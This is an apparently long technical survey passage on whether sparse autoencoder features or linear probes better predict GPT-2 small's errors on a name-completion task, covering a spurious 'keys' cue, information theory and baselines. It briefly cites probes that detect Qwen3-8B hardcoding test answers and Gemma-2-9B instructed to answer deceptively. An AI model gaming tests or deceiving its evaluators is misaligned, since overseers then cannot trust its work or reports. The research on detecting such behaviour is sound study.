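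Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does this. Its 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, each contain 12 attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another. Heads in the earlier layers detect the repeated name. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 then direct attention away from it, and three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 copy the other name to the output.

This work explains the model's successes much better than its errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested four circuits, subsets of the model's components that are supposed to account for its behaviour on a task. They ran each circuit while replacing the rest of the model's activations with averages. The circuits gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong.

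### The prompts and their error labels

Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated their 300 prompts from four sentence templates, 29 first names, eight locations and eight objects (a drink, the keys, a book, the ball, the gift, a card, the bag and the flowers). GPT-2 small continued each prompt by greedy decoding, and they counted its answer as right only if the first word exactly matched the name of the indirect object. The model succeeded on 239 prompts (79.7%) and failed on 61.

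Other researchers report far fewer errors on this task. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the subject's name in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, and Zhang and colleagues counted 225 errors in 26,000 prompts. The blog post *gpt 2 sometimes fails at ioi* reports that the model gave the wrong name a higher probability in 1.348% of about nine million prompts. Those prompts covered every combination of the original names, places and objects in half of the original templates.

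The difference probably comes from the labelling rule. These three results come from comparing the scores of the two names and ignoring every other word, while Moghadasi and Ghaderi count any word except the correct name as a failure. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, lists GPT-2 small's most probable next words for a prompt about John giving Mary a bottle of milk. "Mary" has a probability of 70.1%, followed by "the" (4.7%), "John" (4.5%) and "them" (4.1%). The wrong name is about as likely as "the" or "them" here, so some of the 61 failures may be reasonable continuations like these. The paper does not list the model's answers, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi released them with their code.

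They describe their accuracy as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the earlier paper gives no exact-match accuracy. Its closest measure is the average probability of the correct name, which was 49%. GPT-2 small rarely gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one until Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the correct name, which raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%.

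### Activations, features and classifiers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi read the residual stream at the input to layer 8, where each token has a vector of 768 numbers. Most of the heads that deal with the repeated name have run by this point, but the name mover heads have not. They expected the vector to already contain information about the candidate answers. They also chose layer 8 because its SAE features have some of the most thorough public descriptions.

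The SAE comes from a public set that Joseph Bloom released in 2024, with one SAE for each layer. According to the accompanying page, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, the SAEs were trained on 300 million tokens of web text, and each dictionary is 32 times the width of the residual stream, which makes 24,576 features.

For each prompt, Moghadasi and Ghaderi encoded the last three tokens separately and averaged each feature's values. If a prompt ends in "gave the bag to", those tokens are "the", "bag" and "to". The average therefore includes the object's token, so a feature that responds to one particular object can affect the result directly.

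They then compared each feature's average on failures with its average on successes, using a t-test and Cohen's $d$. At the usual 5% threshold, about 1,200 of the 24,576 features would pass by chance even if none were related to failure. They therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. Under this rule, the smallest p-value has to be below about two in a million. They preferred a strict rule because they planned to interpret the selected features by hand. 146 features passed, and 105 had a $d$ above 0.8 or below −0.8, a common threshold for a large effect. About 96% of the dictionary had a $d$ between −0.2 and 0.2.

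For the comparison, they ranked the features by the absolute value of $d$ and trained class-weighted logistic regressions both on feature sets of increasing size and on the raw activations. The AUCs below are averages over five folds.

| Inputs to the classifier | Mean AUC | Standard deviation across folds |
|---|---|---|
| Top feature | 0.839 | 0.035 |
| Top 5 features | 0.838 | 0.034 |
| Top 10 features | 0.837 | 0.036 |
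| Top 20 features | 0.872 | 0.032 |
| Top 50 features | 0.920 | 0.017 |
| Top 100 features | 0.927 | 0.011 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 | 0.017 |
| Raw activations (768 numbers) | 0.929 | 0.023 |

The feature sets came from a single ranking on all 300 prompts, including those later used for testing, so selection leakage may have raised their scores slightly. The paper does not state whether the raw activations were averaged over the same three tokens. If they came from the last token alone, they gave the probe less direct access to the object than the features did.

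Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that the SAE makes the signal easier to interpret but adds no predictive power. The table supports their conclusion about predictive power, since nothing in it clearly outperforms the raw activations. The flat start of the curve suggests that the top ten features are redundant, and examining the first one shows what they probably have in common.

### What the top feature detects

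The top feature, number 17,491, has a $d$ of 2.93, with an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked it up in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features with automatically written descriptions. One description is "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts", with a label score of 96 out of 100.

None of the prompts are about cryptography, but one of the eight objects is "the keys". The feature was active on 45 prompts, 42 of them failures, and these were essentially the 45 prompts that contain "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Here the feature responded to ordinary door keys, though its description may well be accurate for most text on the web.

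The published averages also show that the feature is almost equally active on the "keys" prompts the model gets wrong and those it gets right, so it does not distinguish between them. If its value is zero on all other prompts, an average of 10.285 over the 61 failures means an average of 10.285 × 61/42, or about 14.9, over the 42 failures with "keys". The same calculation for the successes gives 0.182 × 239/3, or about 14.5, over the three successes with "keys".

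The other nine features in the top ten seem to respond to the same cue. A feature equally active on all 45 "keys" prompts and inactive on the rest would have an average activation about 55 times higher on failures than on successes, because "keys" prompts make up 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. For the top ten features, this ratio ranges from about 43 to 77, although their activation levels differ by a factor of about 20. Moghadasi and Ghaderi released the activation data but do not report which prompts activate the other nine features, so the shared cue is an inference from the averages. It would explain why the AUC stays at 0.84.

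The reason GPT-2 small fails on these prompts is less clear. The model may continue with "the" because "the keys to" often begins a phrase such as "the keys to the car". If so, many of the failures would have little to do with confusing two people. Checking the released answers could settle the question.

Earlier research on the task may never have used this object, so it offers little help. Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that their eight objects come from the original lists. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which describes the same task, lists the objects as ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack. Only "drink" is also among Moghadasi and Ghaderi's eight.

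### A text search for "keys"

If the top feature only detects a word, a text search should predict failure equally well. Moghadasi and Ghaderi did not run one, but their counts are enough to calculate its AUC. The search flags every prompt that contains "keys" and no others. It catches 42 of the 61 failures and wrongly flags 3 of the 239 successes. The formula for a yes/no predictor gives

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + \frac{42}{61} - \frac{3}{239}}{2} \approx 0.838.$$

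The feature's AUC was 0.839. If the feature is active on exactly the "keys" prompts, its exact values affect only the order of the prompts within that group. Its AUC over all 300 prompts could then range only from 0.834 to 0.842, so it could not differ much from the AUC of a score that only marks whether a prompt is a "keys" prompt.

This feature comes from an SAE with 24,576 features and has a high label score, but it predicts failure only about as well as a text search for "keys", which needs no access to the model's activations. The SAE did draw attention to "keys" before anyone had thought to search for it. A table of failure rates by object would have shown the same effect, but only someone who suspected that the object mattered would have had reason to make one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found the effect during the analysis and had not designed the prompts to test for it.

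### Splitting the pairs

The probe's AUC of 0.929 is well above 0.838, so it must detect something besides the word "keys". The pair-counting definition of AUC gives a way to estimate how much. Pairing each failure with each success gives 61 × 239 = 14,579 pairs, which fall into four groups according to whether "keys" appears in both prompts, only the failed one, only the successful one, or neither.

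| Failure has "keys" | Success has "keys" | Number of pairs | Share of all pairs | Result of the text search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 42 × 236 = 9,912 | 68.0% | Won |
| No | No | 19 × 236 = 4,484 | 30.8% | Tied |
| Yes | Yes | 42 × 3 = 126 | 0.9% | Tied |
| No | Yes | 19 × 3 = 57 | 0.4% | Lost |

Any classifier that gives the "keys" prompts the highest scores ranks 68% of all pairs correctly from that alone. Both the probe and the larger feature sets can easily do this, so most of each AUC comes from these pairs. Differences between good classifiers must come almost entirely from the 4,484 pairs in which neither prompt contains "keys".

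The paper gives no AUC for these pairs, but it can be estimated under three assumptions. The probe ranks every "keys" prompt above every other prompt, it does no better than guessing within the "keys" group, and the average over five folds is close to what a single count over all the pairs would give. An AUC of 0.929 then corresponds to about 13,544 pairs won. Of these, 9,912 come from the easy pairs and 63 from guessing on the 126 pairs within the "keys" group. If $A$ is the AUC on the prompts without "keys", then

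$$9{,}912 + 63 + 4{,}484\,A \approx 13{,}544, \qquad A \approx 0.80.$$

The result depends somewhat on the assumptions. If the probe won every pair that involves a "keys" prompt, including the 57 that the text search loses, $A$ would be 0.77, the lowest value compatible with 0.929. If it won only 98% of the 9,912 easy pairs, with the other assumptions unchanged, $A$ would be 0.84. Either way, the probe does much better than chance on these prompts, but less well than 0.929 suggests.

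The same calculation for the feature sets helps explain the shape of the curve. On the prompts without "keys", the implied AUC is 0.50 for the top feature, the top 5 and the top 10, which is no better than guessing. It rises to 0.61 with 20 features, 0.77 with 50, 0.79 with 100 and 0.81 with the full dictionary. The ranking put features for "keys" ahead of features that help predict the other failures. A short list of top features would therefore mislead a reader about what predicts failure, because it would leave out nearly everything except that one word.

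The estimate of 0.80 also depends on only 19 failures, the ones that lack the word "keys", or about four in each test fold. Moving one of them from the bottom of the probe's ranking to the top would raise the overall AUC by about 0.016. That is much larger than the gap between the probe and the top 100 features, which is 0.002, or about 29 pairs out of 14,579. The two classifiers may predict these 19 failures equally well, but there are too few cases to show it.

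Some of the remaining signal may also be in the text. Failure rates for the other seven objects ranged from 0.0% to 16.2%, so a classifier given only the object would probably beat the search for "keys". The names could matter too, since the errors in the run through nine million prompts clustered around particular names. When the subject was Lisa and the indirect object was Katie, the model had almost no preference for the correct name on average.

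Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated their feature-by-feature tests on the 255 prompts without "keys". Only five features passed, compared with 146 on the full set, and the largest $d$ was about 1.40. The drop is partly due to the smaller number of failures, since a t-test with 19 can detect only large differences. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe the remaining signal as real but small, and found no clear pattern in it.

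Moghadasi and Ghaderi also looked at features that were more active on successes, such as feature 10,036, which is described as relating to granting or offering something to others. Its average activation was 2.75 on successes and 1.19 on failures. It responds most strongly to words such as "to" and "unto", and they suggest that it may reflect the model correctly processing a transfer between two people. But more than two thirds of the failures are on "keys" prompts, so a feature that is less active after "keys" would produce the same gap. On the prompts without "keys", the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

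### Removing the feature

A feature that predicts failure may also help to cause it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's first explanation was that the word "keys" activated a representation of cryptographic keys, which then interfered with the choice of name. To test it, they removed the feature by ablation. At every token position they replaced the residual stream vector $x$ with

$$x' = x - z_i\,d_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the activation value of feature 17,491 at that position and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The later layers then ran on the changed vectors. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy on the "keys" prompts should have risen towards the model's usual level.

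Instead, accuracy on the 45 "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two, which is too small a change to support a conclusion. Accuracy on the other 255 prompts did not change, but this was almost guaranteed because the feature barely activates on them, so the ablation had almost nothing to subtract.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer three interpretations of this result and do not choose between them. The most cautious is that the feature is a by-product. The model's processing of the sentence may already have gone wrong by layer 8, in which case the feature only indicates that "keys" was in the prompt.

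Another possibility is that several features share the causal role, so removing one is not enough. The averages for the top ten make this plausible, because at least nine other features seem to carry the same information and the ablation left them in place. GPT-2 small also has backup components for this task. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their role. Zhang and colleagues found that errors, too, can depend on many components. Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced 14.2% of GPT-2 small's errors on new prompts, and adding 63 more combinations of attention head and token position raised this to 75.1%. In these errors, the model preferred the wrong name, so their causes may differ from those of the "keys" failures.

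The remaining possibility is that the ablation came too late in the network. Neuronpedia lists a layer 4 feature with the description "words related to encryption keys", so a similar representation exists well before layer 8. Attention heads in layers 4 to 7 could have carried its effects to other token positions, where subtracting one direction at layer 8 would not remove them. Repeating the ablation at each earlier layer, with all ten features removed together, would test this explanation and the idea that the features share a role.

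Accuracy was also a coarse outcome measure, because it changes only when a different word becomes the most probable one. If the ablation had raised the probability of the correct name from 10% to 25% while "the" stayed at 40%, accuracy would have been the same. The change in the name's logit would have shown whether the feature had any effect.

### Five sets of prompts

Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated five sets of 300 prompts, each with a different random seed, to check whether the findings depended on the particular prompts. They used the same model and SAE throughout. The failure rate on "keys" prompts ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%, with a mean of 85.2%, so the effect of the word is robust. Overall accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%. The set used for the main results had both the lowest accuracy and the highest failure rate on "keys", which suggests that the word usually accounts for somewhat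 less of the AUC than it did in that set.

Feature 17,491 had the largest $d$ in only one of the five sets. Feature 7,536 came first in two, and features 10,960 and 19,149 in one each. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore caution against naming any one feature as the main correlate of failure.

The instability looks less serious if the features are near-duplicates. All three replacements were in the top five of the original ranking, with $d$ between 2.78 and 2.90, compared with 2.93 for the top feature, so a slightly different set of prompts is enough to change their order. The cue was probably the same in every set, and only the feature that represented it best changed. The instability still affects how the results are interpreted, because the top features could have different descriptions, and a researcher who had started with another seed might have interpreted the same word differently.

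### How far the result extends

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested one layer of GPT-2 small, with one SAE, on one task. The model has 124 million parameters and cannot follow instructions. Slightly larger models rarely prefer the wrong name. In the run through nine million prompts, the error rate was 0.044% for GPT-2 Medium and 0.064% for GPT-2 Large. The feature descriptions were machine-written, and one person interpreted them in a single pass.

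The prompts also limit the results, because with four templates and eight objects, one unusual word can account for more than two thirds of all failures. That is unlikely in a varied set of real questions. Moghadasi and Ghaderi warn against using their AUCs to estimate how well a monitor would work on data without such a dominant word. They recommend that anyone who reuses the task leave out objects with a second common meaning or report the results for each object separately.

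## What it means for one representation to be more informative

On the name-completion task, the classifier on the full SAE dictionary had a very slightly higher AUC than the linear probe. Even if the gap were wider, the features could not be more informative about errors than the activations in the information-theoretic sense. The SAE computes its features from the activations, and no computation can add information about the label that its input lacked. It can, however, make existing information easier for a simple classifier to use.

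### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures what an input $X$ reveals about a label $Y$ by the mutual information

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the input. $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the input and doing any calculation on it. With 61 failures in 300 prompts, $H(Y)$ is about 0.73 bits, so no input could carry more than that about the labels.

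Let $X$ be the activation vector and $Z = f(X)$ the features that the encoder computes from it. The data processing inequality states that

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

Anyone who has $X$ can run the encoder to obtain $Z$, so any prediction possible from the features is also possible from the activations. The two sides of the inequality are equal when the encoder discards nothing relevant to the label. The inequality holds even if the SAE was trained on hundreds of millions of tokens, far more text than the probe's training set, because the trained encoder is a fixed function.

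The inequality requires both classifiers to start from the same vectors. Features from layer 12 can carry information that the layer 8 vector at the same position lacks, because attention may have copied it from another token between those layers. The inequality also requires that neither the encoder nor the choice of where to apply it depend on the label. The readings that Nourbakhsh and colleagues took at the text of the correct option do not meet this second condition.

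Pooling can break the condition without anyone noticing. If Moghadasi and Ghaderi's probe used only the last token's vector, their three-token feature averages drew on two vectors the probe never received. Averaging the raw activations over the same three tokens would not fully fix this. Suppose one coordinate is 1 and −1 on the two tokens of one prompt, and 0 on both tokens of another. Both averages are 0, so a probe on the averages cannot tell the prompts apart. A feature that is active when the coordinate is positive averages 0.5 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. The inequality still holds here, but only when the features are compared with the full set of token vectors before averaging.

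Even where Shannon information applies, it does little to show which representation is more informative. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that BERT, an early language model, computes its vectors from the sentence, so the vectors cannot contain more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does. If every sentence also produces different vectors, which is almost certain, the vectors and the sentence contain exactly the same amount of information about it.

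The same argument applies to errors. Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the model's answer and therefore the label, so the text of the 300 prompts contains all 0.73 bits of information about the label. Unless prompts with different labels share an activation vector, the activations also contain all of it, and the features probably do too. The three are then equally informative by this measure, but someone with only the text might have to run GPT-2 small to find out which prompts it gets wrong.

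### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure what a limited family of predictors can get out of an input. Call the family $\mathcal V$. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that any member can reach,

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big],$$

where $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the true label. The usable information is the improvement over the best predictor that never sees the input:

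$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, $\mathcal V$-information is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only logistic regressions, it is how much lower the log loss is for the best linear probe than for always predicting the overall error rate. AUC is related but different, since it depends only on the order of the scores.

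Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the original text from the encrypted version, so both have the same mutual information with any label. But a realistic classifier can predict almost nothing about the label from the encrypted version.

Processing a representation can help a linear classifier even if the processing isn't meaningful. When Alain and Bengio attached linear classifiers to an untrained network with random weights, their test error on images of handwritten digits fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers. Most of the improvement came at the first ReLU. A linear classifier could therefore do better on an SAE's features than on the raw activations even if the features didn't represent anything meaningful.

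The claim that features are more informative than activations is incomplete without a specified classifier. It could mean that a logistic regression predicts errors better from all the features in the dictionary than from the activations. It could also mean that a few features predict errors as well as all 768 activation values, or that a classifier trained on features needs fewer labelled prompts.

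A researcher has to vary the number of labels to test the claim about them. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from $N$ examples. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so four times as many labels halve it, and it is larger for richer families of predictors. A classifier on eight features might beat the probe when both are trained on 50 labels and lose to it when both are trained on 5,000, and both results would be correct.

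Researchers disagree about how powerful the classifier should be. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing one available, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of the true mutual information. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a powerful classifier may compute the property itself. At the extreme, GPT-3, used as a "probe" on the input tokens, could detect almost any property, whether or not the model under study represents it.

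Linear probes can mislead in the same way. If a model represents "red" and "triangle" separately, a probe that adds the two directions will seem to have found a "red triangle" feature. An operator who only wants to catch errors can ignore this problem and use whatever predicts best, but it matters when someone treats the score as evidence of how the model represents something.

### A toy example, in both directions

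Suppose that one activation coordinate, $x$, takes the values −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 equally often, and that the model errs at −2 and 2. A linear probe computes $wx + b$. If $w$ is positive, the failure at 2 scores higher than both successes and the failure at −2 scores lower than both, so the probe ranks two of the four failure–success pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.5. A negative $w$ swaps the roles of the two failures, and $w = 0$ makes every pair a tie, so every linear probe on $x$ has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

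Feature activations in a typical SAE cannot be negative, so a dictionary might represent this coordinate with two features, $z_1 = \max(0, x-1)$ and $z_2 = \max(0, -x-1)$.

| $x$ | Model's answer | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_1 + z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Either feature alone catches half the failures with no false alarms, so its AUC is (1 + 0.5 − 0)/2 = 0.75. A logistic regression on both features can use their sum, which ranks every failure above every success, so its AUC is 1. On a plot against $k$, the feature curve would rise from 0.75 to 1, while the linear probe's line would stay at 0.5.

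Together, the two features hold no more information about the label than the coordinate $x$ does, though, because both representations determine the label and so carry the full 1 bit. The features only raise the amount that a logistic regression can use, from 0 bits to 1. Giving the probe $x^2$ as a second input also raises its AUC to 1, because $x^2$ is 4 on failures and 0.25 on successes. A neural network with two hidden units would do equally well, and could learn exactly $z_1$ and $z_2$.

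An SAE encoder followed by a logistic regression is a network with one hidden layer, whose units were trained to reconstruct activations rather than to predict errors. A small nonlinear probe on the raw activations is therefore a fairer comparison than a linear probe alone. The difference between the two probes can be large, as Lugoloobi and colleagues found for GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort.

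The opposite result is just as easy to construct. Suppose a second coordinate, $u$, is 0.1 when the model is about to err and 0 otherwise, and $x$ is now unrelated to errors. A linear probe on the activations has an AUC of 1, and the small size of $u$ doesn't hurt the probe after standardisation.

Whether the SAE represents $u$ depends on its training loss. A feature for $u$ alone, with a direction of length 1 and activation $a$, changes the loss on an error prompt from $0.1^2$ to $(0.1-a)^2 + \lambda a$. For any $\lambda$ above 0.2, this loss is lowest at $a = 0$, so the SAE minimizes its loss by not representing $u$. If every feature depends only on $x$, the features have an AUC of 0.5. A nonlinear classifier on them cannot do better, because this time the features contain no information about $u$.

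### What an SAE leaves out

In a real SAE, the missing part is the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$, where $x$ is again the whole activation vector. The weighted sum that a linear probe computes splits exactly in two:

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\hat{x} + w\cdot e, \qquad w\cdot\hat{x} = w\cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

The part from the reconstruction is a constant plus a weighted sum of feature activations, so a logistic regression on the full dictionary could reproduce it, given enough labels. The regression has no such direct access to $w\cdot e$.

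*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measured this split for a published probe on Qwen3-8B. The probe detects code that passes the visible tests only by hardcoding their answers. Of the probe's margin of 3.84, the reconstruction accounted for 1.00 (26%) and the reconstruction error for 2.84 (74%). Removing 50 features that contributed strongly to the probe's output changed 32.7% of its predictions from the reconstruction, but only 2.1% of its predictions from the full activations. The probe therefore depends on something that the SAE leaves out. A new classifier trained on the features might still predict the same label in another way, so the split does not prove that the features lack the information.

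Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that reconstruction errors have a lot of structure, so they matter more than random noise would. For SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a linear map from the activation vector to the error vector on 150,000 tokens and tested it on 97,000 others. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. This suggests that there are large groups of directions that SAEs mostly fail to learn but that a linear probe on the raw activations can use.

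Enlarging an SAE's dictionary removes only part of its reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues found that large and small SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly. In the middle layers, the amount of error that the linear map could not predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, when the number of active features was fixed. Replacing the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely changed the error that the linear map could not predict. The language model also uses information that the SAE leaves out. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the model's next-token predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

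Quality scores for SAEs do not reliably measure these losses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the literature uses "dark matter" for several different quantities. The most common score, the share of variance explained, can also be nearly perfect when much is missing. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction. A few very large activation values cause this, and they can be almost the same whatever the text.

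SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly. If that direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported unexplained share. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. For GPT-2, where $w_1$ is 0.97, an SAE that explained 99.6% of the total variance left about 14% of the rest unexplained. Training the SAE without the dominant direction cut the remaining error by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% for the other models they tested. A signal that predicts the language model's errors could easily lie in the variance that is still unexplained.

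### Simulations with known features

In a real model, nobody knows which features a dictionary should contain. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a "parent" feature is. They then trained SAEs with 4,096 features on 200 million samples. The best type was the Matryoshka SAE, which must reconstruct the input from nested parts of its dictionary as well as from the whole. Its mean F1 score was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regressions on the activations.

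The gap does not measure missing information, because the two scores are not directly comparable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each SAE feature to the true feature with the most similar direction and counted any activation above zero as a detection. The SAE features had no labels or tuned thresholds, while each logistic regression probe was trained on labels for its own feature. The SAE also had only one feature for every four true ones, and the probes covered only the 4,096 most frequent true features.

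The result mainly matters for claims about $k=1$. It shows that a single SAE feature can detect a concept imperfectly even when every concept is a linear direction by construction, so the SAE is the cause. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more extreme simulation, in which one type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 true features.

Linear probes have limits of their own. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish between storing a feature linearly and being able to read it linearly. Suppose that a model stores feature $j$ along the direction $a_j$, and that the probe for feature $i$ has direction $b_i$. The probe's estimate is

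$$\hat{z}_i = \sum_j z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j),$$

so every other active feature can disturb it. If $s$ features are active at once, keeping each disturbance below about $1/s$ of the tolerated error is enough to keep the total within bounds. Garg and colleagues prove that reading all the features this way takes roughly $s^2$ dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Nonlinear methods that exploit sparsity need only about $s$.

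*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the formulas to a million features, 100 of them active at once. Nonlinear recovery would take about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, while a typical model has 4,096. These estimates assume the unknown constants in the formulas equal 1. They are also for recovering every feature accurately, so a linear probe may still detect a particular error signal.

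Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested linear probes and SAEs in simulations where the label depended on one feature. The test data consisted of combinations of features left out of the training data, so a classifier could do well in training by tracking a feature that always accompanied the relevant one, and then fail the test. They compared both methods with classical sparse coding, which learns a dictionary and then solves a separate optimisation problem for each input. With up to 500 true features, sparse coding reached 92% accuracy on the new combinations, compared with 83% for the linear probe. When the researchers supplied the true dictionary, sparse coding reached about 97% at every size they tried.

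SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations in these simulations. Replacing the SAE's encoder with sparse coding on the same dictionary didn't help much, so the main problem was that the dictionary's directions were wrong. With many more features, sparse coding also failed to learn a good dictionary and performed worse than the linear probe.

The differences were much smaller on activations from Gemma-2-2B. Across eight text-classification tasks, mean accuracy was 95.8% for sparse coding, 95.6% for the linear probe and 94.6% for the SAE. Those tasks did not involve new combinations of features, so it is unclear whether probes on real models have the weakness seen in the simulations.

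### What a gap or a tie in AUC implies

If a linear probe has a higher AUC than a classifier on SAE features, the features may still contain the information the probe uses. The feature set may be too small, the labels too few, or the relevant pattern nonlinear. Missing information is also hard to demonstrate in principle, because a classifier's loss gives only a lower bound on the information in its input. Pimentel and colleagues show that if the expected log loss is $L$, the input carries at least $H(Y) - L$ of information about $Y$. Suppose the held-out loss on the GPT-2 small data were 0.45 bits for the probe and 0.50 for the features. The activations would then carry at least 0.28 bits and the features at least 0.23, but both could carry the full 0.73 bits of $H(Y)$.

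A more direct test is to train one linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, as researchers at Google DeepMind have done, and another on the reconstruction error. If only the second probe predicts the label, the SAE's dictionary probably doesn't capture the signal.

If both classifiers start from the same vectors, the features cannot hold more information than the activations, even if they give a higher AUC. The higher AUC may arise because the encoding suits a linear classifier better, as in the toy example. The comparison may also have been uneven, because of extra tokens, selection leakage or a poorly tuned probe, or the test set may have contained too few failures. If a small nonlinear probe on the raw activations closes the gap, the SAE probably made the signal easier for a linear classifier to use.

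Two classifiers can have the same AUC while using different signals. Both features in the toy example have an AUC of 0.75, but they catch entirely different failures. In GPT-2 small, the near-tie between the probe and the top 100 features comes mostly from the "keys" prompts, so it is little evidence of whether they agree on the other 19 failures.

Even two linear probes with similar accuracy can give the most weight to different features. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic regressions with several penalty strengths on a true/false task, and all reached at least 98% training accuracy. Of the 30 SAE features with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe, about 23 were also in the top 30 under a mild penalty, but only about 4 were under the strongest.

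To check whether the activations and sparse features carry overlapping information, a researcher can train one classifier on both. If adding the features to the activations does not improve predictions on new prompts, the features probably give that classifier no new information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the corresponding quantity, the usable information that one input provides beyond another.

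A high AUC also does not show whether the model uses the signal. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls it well established that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it is causally used. Tiwari and colleagues tested for causal use in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true. A truth probe on its activations had an AUC of 0.98. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the direction affected the output.

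Removing the 16 SAE features best aligned with the probe changed 6.1% of the answers, compared with 0.8% for random features. Removing a different set of 16, chosen by both alignment and activation strength, changed 17.6%. A list of the features closest to a probe's direction can therefore miss most of those that affect the model's answers.

Removing features can also change a model's answers without making them more accurate. Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features that ranked high for both alignment with the probe and estimated influence on the answer. Of the 90 answers that changed, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

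## What each baseline rules out

The SAE may contribute little to a feature set's high AUC. The raw activations, a random dictionary, the words of the prompt or the model's own output probabilities might rank the failures just as well. Each baseline removes one part of the method, and if the AUC hardly changes, that part was not responsible for the high AUC.

### A tuned probe on the raw activations

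The linear probe tests whether predicting errors requires an SAE. The result can depend on how well the probe is tuned. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes to detect responses with claims that the accompanying documents did not support, using 15,090 labelled responses with up to 5,120 activation values each. With the default L2 penalty ($C=1$), the probe on the largest model separated its training examples almost perfectly (AUC 0.9995) but scored only 0.801 on the test set. Across four models, tuning $C$ on the training data raised the test AUC from 0.786–0.851 to 0.886–0.900, so a feature set that scored 0.87 would have outperformed the probes only if they were left untuned.

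A small neural network trained on the raw activations tests whether the SAE helps only because its encoder is nonlinear. However, the network can do poorly even when the activations predict errors well. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one with 256 hidden units on just 458 programming problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, its AUC was 0.56, against 0.91 for the linear probe, so it makes sense to report both the network and the linear probe.

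Delisle and Tan compared several kinds of classifier input on the same texts, choosing the SAE features by mutual information. The classifiers had to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions, which are properties of the text and not errors of the model. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four tasks.

| Inputs to the classifier | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
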